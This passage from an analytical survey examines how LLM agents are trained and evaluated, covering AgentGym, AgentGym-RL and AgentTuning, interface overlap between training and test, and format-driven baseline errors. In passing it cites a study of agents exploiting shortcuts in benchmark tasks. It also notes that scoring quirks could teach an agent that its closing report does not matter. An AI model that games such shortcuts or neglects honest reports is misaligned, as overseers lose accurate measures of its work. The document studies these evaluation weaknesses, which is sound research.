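The conference version also reports how the agents did on tasks they had not trained on. Some were new tasks in familiar environments, ALFWorld and BabyAI, and others were in entirely new environments, Academia and Sheet.

| Agent | ALFWorld, new tasks | Academia | Sheet | BabyAI, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B, untrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
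| AgentLM-7B | 57.7 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| Small imitation | 60.8 | 20.0 | 24.3 | 6.2 |
| Large imitation | 64.9 | 20.0 | 25.2 | 6.1 |
| AgentEvol | 67.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 6.2 |

Xi and colleagues read this as strong generalisation. The household result partly supports them because 67.5% is a solid score on new tasks, though the action names and sentence templates were familiar. The other columns are less convincing. In Academia, AgentEvol and imitation differ by one task out of 20. Academia and Sheet also come from AgentBoard, an older benchmark that supplied the weather, film and to-do environments used in training, so the agents had practised on similar tasks.

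The BabyAI result is unusual. AgentEvol scored 82.7 on the regular test but 6.2 on the new tasks, which use the same grid world and the same kinds of command, so knowing the interface was clearly not enough. The agent may have learned routines for particular tasks, or the new tasks may be much harder. A GPT-4-Turbo score on the new tasks would help to decide between these explanations, but the comparison includes no commercial model.

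### AgentGym-RL

AgentEvol learns in large batches and only from its successes, whereas ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning updates the model continually as it acts and also penalises behaviour that leads to failure. The 2025 version of AgentGym tested the ordinary approach with PPO, a standard algorithm. PPO scored 68.0 in the shop, 83.5 in the household and 69.8 in BabyAI, below AgentEvol in all three, and used about fifteen times the training resources. Training in several environments at once was so unstable that Xi and colleagues trained in one at a time.

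In September 2025, much of the same group had better results. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, kept AgentGym's services and client, repaired faults such as memory leaks that had crashed long training runs, and trained newer models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, without any imitation beforehand. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

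$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)},$$

and the training makes the steps of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. With four attempts of which one succeeds, the success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four fail, the comparison gives no signal, so the starting model has to succeed at least occasionally. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 42% of TextCraft tasks before training, whereas Llama-2-Chat-7B had solved none. That may be one reason why the imitation stage was no longer necessary.

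In ScalingInter-RL, the main new idea, Xi and colleagues start training with a low limit on the number of turns and raise it in stages, $h_1 < h_2 < \dots < h_n$, so that the agent learns short solutions before it has room for pointless actions. On questions that require a search engine, keeping the limit at ten turns gave fast early progress, but training then collapsed into repetitive and pointless actions. Keeping it at five was stable but left the agent unable to solve longer tasks. A later revision of *AgentGym-RL* tests seven schedules. Limits of 5, 8 and 10 turns, raised every 100 training steps, gave 38.3% on the search questions, and the other schedules gave between 36.8% and 39.1%, so the exact schedule hardly matters.

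The evaluation covers web navigation (WebArena), search, a digital game (TextCraft), movement in a simulated space (BabyAI) and science experiments (SciWorld). For each of these five scenarios, the table compares Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training, against the best commercial model. All the commercial models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Environment | Test tasks | Untrained | Fixed turn limit | Rising turn limit | Best commercial model |
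|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 50 | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 36.0 (o4-mini) |
| Search | 400 | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 49.5 (o3) |
| TextCraft | 100 | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 94.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| BabyAI | 90 | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 94.4 (o3) |
| SciWorld | 200 | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 41.5 (o3) |

Xi and colleagues report an average gain of 33.65 points. The trained model's five scores average 61.8, which matches the figure in the revision but not the 58.6 in the September version. Most of the gain comes from the full training method rather than the rising limit, which adds 2 to 6.5 points over a fixed limit.

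Some of the more detailed results depend on very few tasks. WebArena has 372 training queries and 50 test queries, excluding tasks that change a website's content, so the rising limit beat the fixed one by only two tasks. The untrained model's score of 9.76% isn't possible on 50 tasks. It equals 4 out of 41, so some of its runs are probably missing. Xi and colleagues cite a score of 33.33% at TextCraft's hardest level as a sign of robustness, but judging by the percentages, that level has three tasks and the agent solved one.

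The larger gains are well beyond chance. They are 30 to 56 points in the three simulated worlds and 16 to 20 in WebArena and search. Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulators' clear rules, which give the agent clear feedback. Familiarity with the interface would produce much the same pattern, because an untrained model has seldom seen a simulator's commands but already knows search queries. In one SciWorld example, the untrained model tries to use unusable objects and writes invalid actions. The trained model does neither, and it also gets around obstacles and completes the task. Training evidently taught it which commands work, and perhaps also improved its planning.

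The trained model's advantage over the untrained one shrank to about 7% in SciWorld and 5.5% in search when both had 64 tries at each task. The untrained model could therefore already solve many of these tasks occasionally, and training made success on a single try far more likely. This greater reliability helps anyone who uses the agent, but it is not the same as gaining new abilities.

The revision of *AgentGym-RL* specifies that training and testing both use the ReAct format. Each agent is tested in an environment it trained in. Xi and colleagues write that their agents do well "within in-domain settings" and name adaptation to new environments and unfamiliar tools as a key challenge for future work. Other researchers have since tested how well reinforcement-trained agents transfer between AgentGym's environments.

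## What training and evaluation have in common

Many research groups besides AgentGym's train agents through the same interface as the test. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) says the dominant pattern in agent training is imitating the full text that a stronger model produced. If the stronger model worked in the test environment, that text contains its good decisions and also the test's action names and reply format.

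Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe *AgentTuning* as the first attempt to train language models this way on several kinds of agent task at once. Their models and scores are old, but the team published its prompts, a check for leaked test data and a comparison of training mixtures, which together show in some detail what the agents had seen before the test.

### How AgentTuning made its recordings

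Zeng and colleagues collected a dataset called AgentInstruct from six of AgentBench's eight environments. They used it to fine-tune Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes and named the resulting models AgentLM.

Four of the environments came with training tasks. For the operating system, GPT-4 invented tasks, each with a reference solution and a checking script, and a second copy of GPT-4 tried to solve them. Many of the database tasks came from BIRD, the collection of database questions that AgentGym also uses. For some of these, the developers ran the reference SQL statement, entered its output as the agent's answer and had GPT-4 write the thoughts in the trajectory afterwards. BIRD's questions only read data, so GPT-4 also invented tasks that change it.

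| Environment | Source of the tasks | Tasks | Trajectories kept | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | training split | 954 | 336 | 13.5 |
| Web shopping | training split | 1,485 | 351 | 3.7 |
| Web browsing | training split | 23,378 | 122 | 1.0 |
| Knowledge graph | training split | 2,501 | 324 | 6.0 |
| Operating system | invented by GPT-4 | 647 | 195 | 3.9 |
| Database | invented by GPT-4 | 1,074 | 178 | 2.1 |
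| Database | derived from BIRD | 5,302 | 360 | 2.0 |

GPT-4 acted as the agent, and GPT-3.5 replaced it for part of the web browsing to save money. Both worked under much the same conditions as a model being tested on AgentBench, with a solved example in the prompt and the same rules for misformatted and repeated replies. Zeng and colleagues kept only runs that earned the full reward, except in web browsing, where two thirds was enough. They kept a run for 1,866 of the 35,341 tasks.

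They then mixed these trajectories with ordinary conversations between people and OpenAI's models. If $\eta$ is the share of agent data, $x$ the instruction and history, and $y$ the reply, the training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{agent}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{general}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

AgentTuning tried values of $\eta$, the share of agent data in the training mixture, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the smallest model and chose 0.2, so four fifths of the mixture was unrelated to agents.

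### What an agent may have seen before the test

A pipeline like this can carry over at least nine things from training to test. Some are worth learning regardless of the test, while others help only on this test.

| Shared element | What a model can pick up from it | Useful elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Task instances | the solution to a particular test task | no |
| Task distribution | which kinds of task occur, and a routine for each, such as find, take, cool, put down | for similar tasks |
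| Environment rules | what each action requires and changes, such as having to open a drawer to see inside | wherever the same rules hold |
| Scoring quirks | what earns the reward, such as the exact form of a final answer | rarely, and some habits do harm |
| Observation wording | where the useful word stands in a fixed sentence, or that "Nothing happened" means an invalid action | hardly |
| Instructions | what the prompt demands, without having to read it | no |
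| Output format | labels such as "THOUGHT:" and "ACTION:" in the right order | with a harness that expects them |
| Action names | "go to", "click[...]", or the commands of SQL and bash | for SQL and bash, yes; for a simulator's own commands, hardly |
| Per-step help | choosing from a list of valid actions instead of working out what is possible | where such a list exists |

AgentTuning's training and test share nearly everything in this table except the task instances. The format of some database recordings may also differ. To have GPT-4 fill in missing thoughts, Zeng and colleagues showed it example logs that use a JSON record with a "thought" and an "sql" field, while the test prompt requires "Action: Operation" followed by a block of SQL. Unless they converted those recordings afterwards, the recordings trained the agent on a different format from the one used in the test.

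Scoring quirks can teach an agent habits that would be wrong elsewhere. Household runs end automatically when the agent reaches the goal, so recordings of successful runs never show the agent having to decide whether it has finished. When a database task is to change the table, the prompt allows any final answer. An agent could learn from this that its closing report doesn't matter, which would be a problem in a job where somebody reads the report.

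The instructions are a subtler case. In the recordings, the household environment always uses the same action name for crossing a room, and the shop always uses the same one for pressing a button. A model can therefore do equally well on the training objective by looking up the name in the prompt or by recalling it from earlier recordings. This gives it little reason to read the list of actions once it has recognised the environment, which it can do from the first sentence of the prompt.

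Training and test tasks must have something in common for a benchmark to measure learning. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether agents improve with experience of business tasks, puts five training tasks and five test tasks into each shared environment. According to the paper, if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, an agent may improve merely by reusing a template. But if the training and test tasks are unrelated, the agent has nothing to transfer, so a lack of improvement isn't evidence about its ability to learn. To avoid both problems, *GDPevo* spreads rules across the training tasks, recombines them in the test tasks and specifies in advance what should carry over and what changes. AgentBench and AgentGym have no such specification.

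### The gains on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zeng and colleagues tested AgentLM in the six held-in environments and in six held-out ones. The held-out set covers science experiments (SciWorld), small computer tasks (MiniWoB++), realistic websites (WebArena), two kinds of question answering (HotpotQA and ReWOO) and AgentBench's card game. Scores are scaled so that 1 is the average of the models compared, as in AgentBench's overall score. GPT-4 scored 2.75 on the held-in environments and 2.13 on the held-out ones.

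| Llama 2 fine-tuned on | 7B held-in | 7B held-out | 13B held-in | 13B held-out | 70B held-in | 70B held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| general conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AgentInstruct only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.10 | 2.47 | 0.87 |
| both (AgentLM) | 1.96 | 0.67 | 2.11 | 0.78 | 2.55 | 1.40 |

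The 7B model improved far more on held-in tasks than on held-out ones. It went from 2% to 84% on household tasks, from 4.4 to 63.6 on shopping tasks and from 0.3% to 30.6% on database tasks, and its overall held-in score rose tenfold. Its overall held-out score rose by 76%. About half of that gain came from MiniWoB++, where the model went from 0% to 28.9%. It did slightly worse than before on WebArena and HotpotQA.

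The 7B model's held-out gain also comes almost entirely from the general conversations. Trained on them alone, it scored 0.64, and adding AgentInstruct raised this to 0.67. Even that small difference is doubtful, because Zeng and colleagues picked the mixing ratio that scored best on these same held-out tasks, and that selection could easily add 0.03. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how agents exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated use of the same test data as one way information about a test reaches a model. At 13B, the model trained on the general conversations alone did slightly better than the one trained on the mixture.

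When trained on AgentInstruct alone, the 7B model fell to 0.09 on held-out tasks, well below the untrained model. Its average on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation also dropped, from 0.63 to 0.22. The training had damaged the model more broadly, so the low held-out score does not prove that the model had learned only the six interfaces.

The 70B model's results are the best evidence for Zeng and colleagues' view that the training brings out general agent abilities. AgentInstruct raised the model's held-out score from 0.98 to 1.40 when added to the general conversations, and from 0.51 to 0.87 without them. The mixing ratio is unlikely to explain a difference of that size, since Zeng and colleagues chose it using the 7B model. They suggest that a model may need to be a certain size to generalise well.

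A held-out environment is a weaker test if its format is familiar from training. The SciWorld prompt opens with the same sentence as the household prompt, "Interact with a household to solve a task", and also calls for thoughts and actions. HotpotQA uses commands such as Search[entity], much like the shop's search[keywords]. A familiar format doesn't guarantee a gain, however, since the 7B model did no better on HotpotQA after training.

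Zeng and colleagues offer one more argument against overfitting. They sorted the failures in three held-in environments and found that AgentLM made far fewer elementary mistakes, such as invalid actions and repeated replies, than the untrained Llama 2. They conclude that Llama 2 already had the ability and that training activated it. That may be so, but a model that had only memorised the valid action names would also stop taking invalid actions. Format errors in the untrained model further complicate the comparison. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on recordings from one environment at a time, it improved mainly in that environment, with some benefit in others.

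### Why the score cannot divide the gain

Gu and colleagues turn this ambiguity into a general argument about what a score can identify. With its steps separated, it runs as follows.

1. The recordings come from environment $E$ through interface $I$, and the test uses the same $E$ and the same $I$.
2. A model that imitates the recordings can improve by learning what the actions do, or by learning to reproduce the names and formats that accompanied success.
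3. On $I$, both kinds of learning make the agent produce more actions that the environment accepts and rewards.
4. The score counts rewards and nothing else.
5. So the score on $I$ can't tell anyone how much each kind of learning contributed.

Two agents can have identical scores before and after training even when only one has learned more about the task. Suppose a household task takes six actions and a single mistake ruins the run. One agent chooses the right action 95% of the time but writes it in an accepted format only 70% of the time, so it completes $(0.95 \times 0.70)^6 \approx 9\%$ of its tasks. Training that corrects only the format raises this to $0.95^6 \approx 74\%$. A second agent always uses an accepted format but chooses the right action only 66.5% of the time. It also completes 9% of its tasks, and training that improves its choices to 95% also raises its score to 74%. Real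 agents can recover from many mistakes, so their gains would be less steep, but their scores still wouldn't show which kind of improvement had occurred.

The logs of a run show whether an agent took fewer invalid actions after training, which would distinguish the two agents in the example. They don't show whether a trained agent writes "go to desk 1" correctly because it read the list of actions in the prompt or because it writes "go to" regardless of what the list contains.

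The second step of the argument requires only that a model could rely on memorised action names. Whether a model does is an empirical question, because a current language model understands that "navigate to" means "go to" and so might not need them. AgentLM, at least, evidently does rely on them, because its score in the shop collapsed when Gu and colleagues renamed the actions there.

The third step is less secure in some environments than in others. The household environment has few action names, and they recur in every task, so memorising them helps a lot. In the database environment, an agent that has memorised the word SELECT still has to write a query that answers a new question. A high database score is therefore better evidence of understanding than a high household score, even when training and test match in every respect.

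A more serious weakness is that two categories, understanding of tools and habits of wording, are too few for nine shared elements. For example, an agent might learn from its recordings that mugs are usually in cabinets or on countertops. This is knowledge of the environment, which fits neither category. It would still help however the actions were renamed, but it would be useless in a web shop. So even if a gain remains after the interface changes, part of it may still be specific to this environment.

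The argument also doesn't show that any particular gain is inflated. The agent may have scored 82 points higher on the household tasks because it learned household work thoroughly.

### Clean test data and a familiar interface

Test-set contamination means that the training data includes test tasks or their answers. It is a different problem from a shared interface, and AgentTuning shows how one can occur without the other.

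Zeng and colleagues worried that GPT-4 might have invented training tasks identical to test tasks, so they searched the training data for ten-token sequences from each test task, allowing up to four mismatches. They called a test task "dirty" if matching sequences covered more than 80% of it, and "clean" if they covered less than 20%. They found 7 dirty and 728 clean tasks among the 1,021 in the test set, and concluded that no test data had leaked.

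That conclusion seems right. Six of the seven dirty tasks are in the household, and the example given is "cool some mug and put it in coffeemachine", which matches "heat some mug and put it in coffeemachine" in the training data. The two tasks have different solutions. However, the check also happened to pick up a task template shared by the training and test data. In the shop, sequences from the training data covered 47% of the test text on average, and only 3 of the 200 tasks counted as clean, mostly because phrases such as "price lower than 60.00 dollars" recur.

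The overlap check could not detect the shared interface, because it evidently compared only the task texts. It found an overlap of 0.34% in the knowledge graph environment. The prompt for that environment describes seven tools over several hundred words, so nearly everything would have matched if the check had included a prompt like this in both the training and test texts.

Developers still check for leaks in this way. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from twelve groups of benchmarks. Its check is more thorough because it also looks for near-duplicates and similar meanings, but it still compares instructions with problem statements and user requests. A training set could pass this check and still use exactly the same tool names and call format as the test.

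In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call the broader phenomenon "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the test during training without using the test data. They don't regard it as malpractice but show that it distorts comparisons. Among 56 language models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute by 7 points on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and by 19 points on GSM8K (school mathematics). When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data for each type of task, the differences shrank to about half a point.

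The researchers then changed only the format of two tests, ARC and HellaSwag, whose questions have four possible answers. In the usual version, the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models did about equally well on this version. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Memorised questions can't explain the lead, since both versions used the same ones, so the newer models must have been better at the multiple-choice format.

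These models answered single questions, whereas an agent has to get the format right at every turn. The format therefore has more chances to affect an agent's score, though the agent could also learn from the error messages it receives.

### When the match is legitimate

A good objection is that a company that needs an agent for one particular system, like the shop owner in the WebShop comparison, should train it on that system. Testing the agent on invented action names would then measure something the company doesn't need. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar point with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at an altitude of 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers did not prohibit such training. Other athletes also took it up.

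The objection is correct about the use it describes. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a benchmark score by itself supports an estimate of how well a model would do on further tasks of the same kind, provided that the test data are independent of the model and are a large enough random sample of such tasks. None of these conditions requires a new interface. A matched interface is even an advantage here, since the test then resembles the intended use.

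AgentLM-7B's household result meets these conditions fairly well. The leak check supports independence, and a rise from 2% to 84% is far more than chance would explain, even with only 50 tasks. For someone who needs these household tasks done through this interface, AgentLM-7B is a better choice than the untrained Llama 2. The result doesn't show that AgentLM-7B beats GPT-4 at these tasks, because GPT-4 scored 78%, only three tasks fewer.

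Any wider claim needs further assumptions that the score cannot justify. The claim that AgentLM is better at household tasks however the commands are worded assumes that wording makes little difference. The claim that it is a better agent in general also assumes that the household, the shop and the other environments are a fair sample of what agents do, and that skill in them carries over to other tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers state the intended claim first, gather evidence for and against each assumption it needs, and then narrow the claim to fit the evidence. For AgentLM's general ability, the relevant evidence is the held-out results, which are weak for the 7B and 13B models and respectable for the 70B model.

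The objection is also weaker when people use the score to rank models, because usually only some of the models have had the practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same preparation before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes how to do this with reinforcement learning and no separate training set, and finds that it makes the ranking of models more consistent between two mathematics tests. Equal preparation makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how any of the models would do with another interface.

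A second benchmark may not show this either. AgentLM-7B completed 84% of the household tasks in AgentBench and 71% of those in AgentGym, but the second result isn't independent confirmation of the first. Both benchmarks use the same simulator, and AgentGym's prompts have much the same interface requirements as AgentTuning's, including the "I think" in the shopping tasks.

A company can often judge, and sometimes control, whether an interface will stay the same. Researchers who train on a public benchmark have less control. AgentBench switched to function calls two years after AgentTuning, so an agent trained on the 1,866 recordings would face a different call format in the current version of the same household. Its old score of 84% doesn't show that it could handle the new format.

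## Baselines that fail on format

A gain is the trained model's score minus its baseline score, so a baseline that is too low inflates it. An untrained model may choose a sensible action but write it in a form the harness can't parse. If training then fixes the format and improves the choices at the same time, the gain overstates how much the choices improved.

### How runs ended in 2023

Liu and colleagues counted how attempts ended in each AgentBench environment, across all 27 models they tested. The figures are percentages of attempts.

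| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Out of turns | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
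| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

More than half of the database attempts ended in an invalid format. Liu and colleagues point out that the format check for this task is strict and allows no retry. They also suspect that the required output is similar but not identical to what some models saw in training, which would explain why models fall back on familiar formats, as GPT-4 did in the Princeton Tigers task.

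The average database score was 13.0%, which means that about a third of the attempts that ended normally succeeded. If the misformatted attempts had been readable and had succeeded at the same rate, the average would have been about 31%. That estimate is probably too high, because models that misformat their replies tend to be weaker at SQL too.

The 64.1% of household attempts that ended in an invalid action are harder to interpret. The permitted actions change from turn to turn, so an action can be invalid because the agent misjudged the room, for example by trying to take a CD out of a closed drawer. The figure combines such mistakes with errors of wording, in unknown proportions. The zeros in the table do not prove good formatting either. The household harness replaces misformatted replies with the closest permitted action, and in the knowledge graph task, a model that keeps getting its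 calls wrong may simply run out of turns.

Invalid formats ended 10.4% of attempts by open models and 6.0% of attempts by commercial ones. Invalid actions ended 13.6% and 4.6%, respectively. Researchers mostly fine-tune open models, so the baselines in training papers tend to come from the group that fails on format more often.

### What AgentTuning repaired

Zeng and colleagues used simple rules to find the first error in each failed run, and found that AgentLM makes fewer elementary mistakes than Llama 2. In one household run, for example, the untrained 70B model repeated the same action until it failed, while AgentLM-70B changed its approach after a setback. In a knowledge graph run, the untrained model received an error message, refused to correct its call and told the user to implement the function. The household failure may reflect poor planning, but the knowledge graph failure looks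 more like a chat model misunderstanding its role, so it is weak evidence of whether the model could query a graph.

Fine-tuning the 70B model on ordinary conversations, with no agent data, also raised its relative score on the six training environments from 0.27 to 0.99, almost a third of the way to AgentLM's 2.55. Those conversations, most of them with GPT-3.5, may have taught it some SQL and planning, but the gain is large enough that the baseline probably understated what the model could do.

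The baselines also differ between papers. AgentBench and AgentTuning both tested the chat versions of Llama 2 on 200 shopping tasks and 300 database tasks, with the same metrics:

| Model | Shop, AgentBench | Shop, AgentTuning | Database, AgentBench | Database, AgentTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11.6 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 25.3 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1 | 67.2 | 36.7 | 15.0 |
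| GPT-4 | 61.1 | 58.6 | 32.0 | 33.7 |

GPT-4's scores barely moved, so the tasks can't simply have become harder. Something in the set-up evidently lowered the weaker models' scores a great deal, though it can't be identified from the scores. AgentLM-13B scored 33.7 on the database tasks, 32 points above AgentTuning's own baseline and 22 above AgentBench's. On the shopping tasks, it gained 64 points over AgentTuning's baseline and 46 over AgentBench's. The smaller figures aren't corrected gains, because AgentLM might also have scored differently in the other set-up, but they show how much the gain depends on the baseline.

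Current papers have the same problem. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement fine-tuning method, reports a 48.0% success rate for GPT-4o on household tasks, a figure taken from earlier work. In AgentBench's function-calling version, GPT-4o scored 28.3%. A trained agent that scored 70% would lead GPT-4o by 22 or 42 points, depending on which baseline the researchers used.

### An invented example with 100 tasks

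Suppose an untrained model attempts 100 tasks through a strict harness. The harness can parse 30 of its runs, and 15 of those succeed. After training, the harness can parse all 100 runs and 55 succeed, a gain of 40 points. Let $q$ be the share of readable runs and $s$ the success rate among them, with subscript 0 before training and 1 after. The gain splits into two parts:

$$q_1 s_1 - q_0 s_0 = (q_1 - q_0)\,s_0 + q_1\,(s_1 - s_0) = 0.70 \times 0.50 + 1 \times 0.05 = 0.35 + 0.05.$$

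Parseable output accounts for 35 of the 40 points and better choices for 5. If the better choices are counted first, the split is 38.5 and 1.5. Both splits assume that the unparseable runs would have succeeded as often as the parseable ones. If the model breaks format mostly on hard tasks, format accounts for less of the gain.

Changes to the test can raise the baseline without any training. The numbers below are also invented. The trained agent scores 55 in every case because it already writes the format correctly.

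| Test set-up | Readable runs | Untrained successes | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict parser, no retry | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| One retry after an error message | 70 | 35 | 20 |
| Lenient parser | 80 | 40 | 15 |
| A few demonstrations in the prompt | 90 | 45 | 10 |

Harnesses differ in how they handle invalid commands. *CAST* (2026) trains agents on games and then tests them on household and shopping tasks. In the household tasks, its harness lists the permitted commands at every turn. If the agent writes an invalid command, the harness rejects it with feedback and the run continues, whereas in AgentBench's database task the run would end.

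Each remedy has side effects. A lenient parser can credit a model with an action it didn't choose. For example, a harness that picks the closest wording might turn "I won't open drawer 1 yet" into "open drawer 1". Demonstrations show how to solve a task as well as how to format a reply, so the last row may understate what the agent learned in training. For a fair comparison, the trained agent also has to get the same help.

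### Reinforcement learning papers with low baselines

The best measurements of this problem come from single-question tests, mostly in mathematics. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call Into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, May 2025) examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most of them, the reported score before reinforcement learning was well below the model's score in its official release or in standardised evaluations. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Likely causes of the low baselines included answer formats, parsing, sampling temperature and missing examples in the prompt.

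One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), drew attention by reporting that even random rewards improve a model's mathematics. In that paper, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training with correct rewards added 28.8 points, and training that rewarded only the answer format added 16.4. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the same untrained model at 64.3%. The format reward had therefore brought the model to about 65%, roughly its score on a better test without training. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 28.8 points to about 13.5.

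A good objection to this arithmetic is that it takes the score before training from one set-up and the score after training from another, and the better set-up might have raised both. Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the trained models, but Hochlehnert and colleagues reran a number of others, with the same software and repeated runs for every model. Three methods that start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%, which is still 12 to 15 points above a fair baseline. The reruns did not reproduce other reported gains. OpenRS had reported improvements of 10 to 15% on several tests for a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. In the rerun, the starting model scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, and the three OpenRS versions scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, with standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points. Format had little to do with that failure, which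 was mainly due to chance on a test with so few problems.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) isolated the effect of format by scoring the same stored outputs with two extractors, programs that find the answer in a model's text. Developers had trained the models on mathematics, and other researchers use multiple-choice tests in other subjects to check whether such training transfers. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B ended one answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After training, it put the letter B in a LaTeX box, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematics. An extractor that reads only boxes counts the second answer and misses the first. On 500 science questions, this extractor showed a gain of 30.6 points, while one that accepts an answer stated in a sentence or a box showed a gain of 9.8.

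Correcting for format reduced the average gain over four pairs of 7B models from 22.5 points to 4.0, and Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to format. An independent estimate, from language models that read a sample of the answers, put the share at 77%. When the prompt asked for boxed answers, the share was still 79%. On ordinary mathematics problems, the correction changed almost nothing because the models already boxed nearly all their answers before training.

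These percentages don't apply to reinforcement learning in general. Lyu supplied the prompts and chose to use box-reading extractors on these tests. An extractor that also looks for letters in the text left much less room for improvement. For a 32B model trained with another method, the format share was only 2.1% because the model already used the box when asked.

### Giving every model the same preparation

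Better parsing helps only with errors that somebody has noticed. The remedy that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose for training on the test task, which is to give every model the same practice before the test, doesn't require anyone to know what the errors are. To measure the effect, they fitted this model to the scores of 56 language models:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

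Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ the compute used to train it, $c_e$ the compute at which models start to beat guessing, $r$ the score from guessing and $\varepsilon$ noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the lead of the newer models at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, and it almost vanished after equal fine-tuning.

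The preparation used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on these data. The copies outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had, and fine-tuning both groups removed the lead. The models' rankings also changed, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and by as many as 21. The Pythia models, an older open family, had scored no better than guessing on MMLU. After preparation, they did about as well as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 relative to the compute used.

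Equal preparation doesn't prove that the newer models led only because they knew the format, since a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems also learns mathematics. It is also expensive, and many tasks have no suitable data. For agents, training two base models on the same trajectories can show which makes the better household agent. But if the aim is to measure what a model learns from the trajectories, training the baseline on them too removes the difference being measured, so the baseline should practice only the format.

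In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward for confidence in their answers. As a control, they trained the same models with a reward for using the right format, whatever the answer. Across six models and five tests, the confidence method added an average of 5.7 points and the format reward 2.8, so about half of the gain was possible without rewarding confidence. The other half supports their view that the method does more than correct the format of answers. On the 2024 AIME problems, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 11.0% to 15.6% with the format reward and to 27.0% with the confidence method.

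Even this control may not isolate the effect of learning the format, because random rewards, which the researchers also tried on Qwen2.5-7B, gave almost exactly the same scores as the format reward. Both may have mostly improved the format, or any training of this kind may help this model a little. An agent version of the control would reward each valid household action whether or not the lamp is lit at the end, and would use the resulting model as the baseline.

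### From single answers to whole runs

These results carry over to agents only in part. Format errors can do more damage in a long run because a single error fails the whole run under a strict harness. A model that formats 98% of its replies correctly loses 2% of single-answer tasks. If its errors are independent, it loses about 10% of five-turn shopping runs and about half of 35-turn household runs. A model that formats almost every reply correctly can therefore have a baseline near zero.

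On the other hand, an agent gets feedback, and a lenient harness lets it use that feedback to correct itself. A model answering a single mathematics question gets no second chance if the grader can't read its answer. The percentages from single questions could therefore be too low for strict agent tests and too high for lenient ones, so Lyu's 82% can't be assumed to hold for household tasks.

Correcting an agent's baseline also takes more work than re-scoring stored answers, which Lyu could do on an ordinary processor. When a harness rejects an agent's third action, the run has no fourth observation, and a more lenient parser can't supply one afterwards, so someone has to run the environment again.

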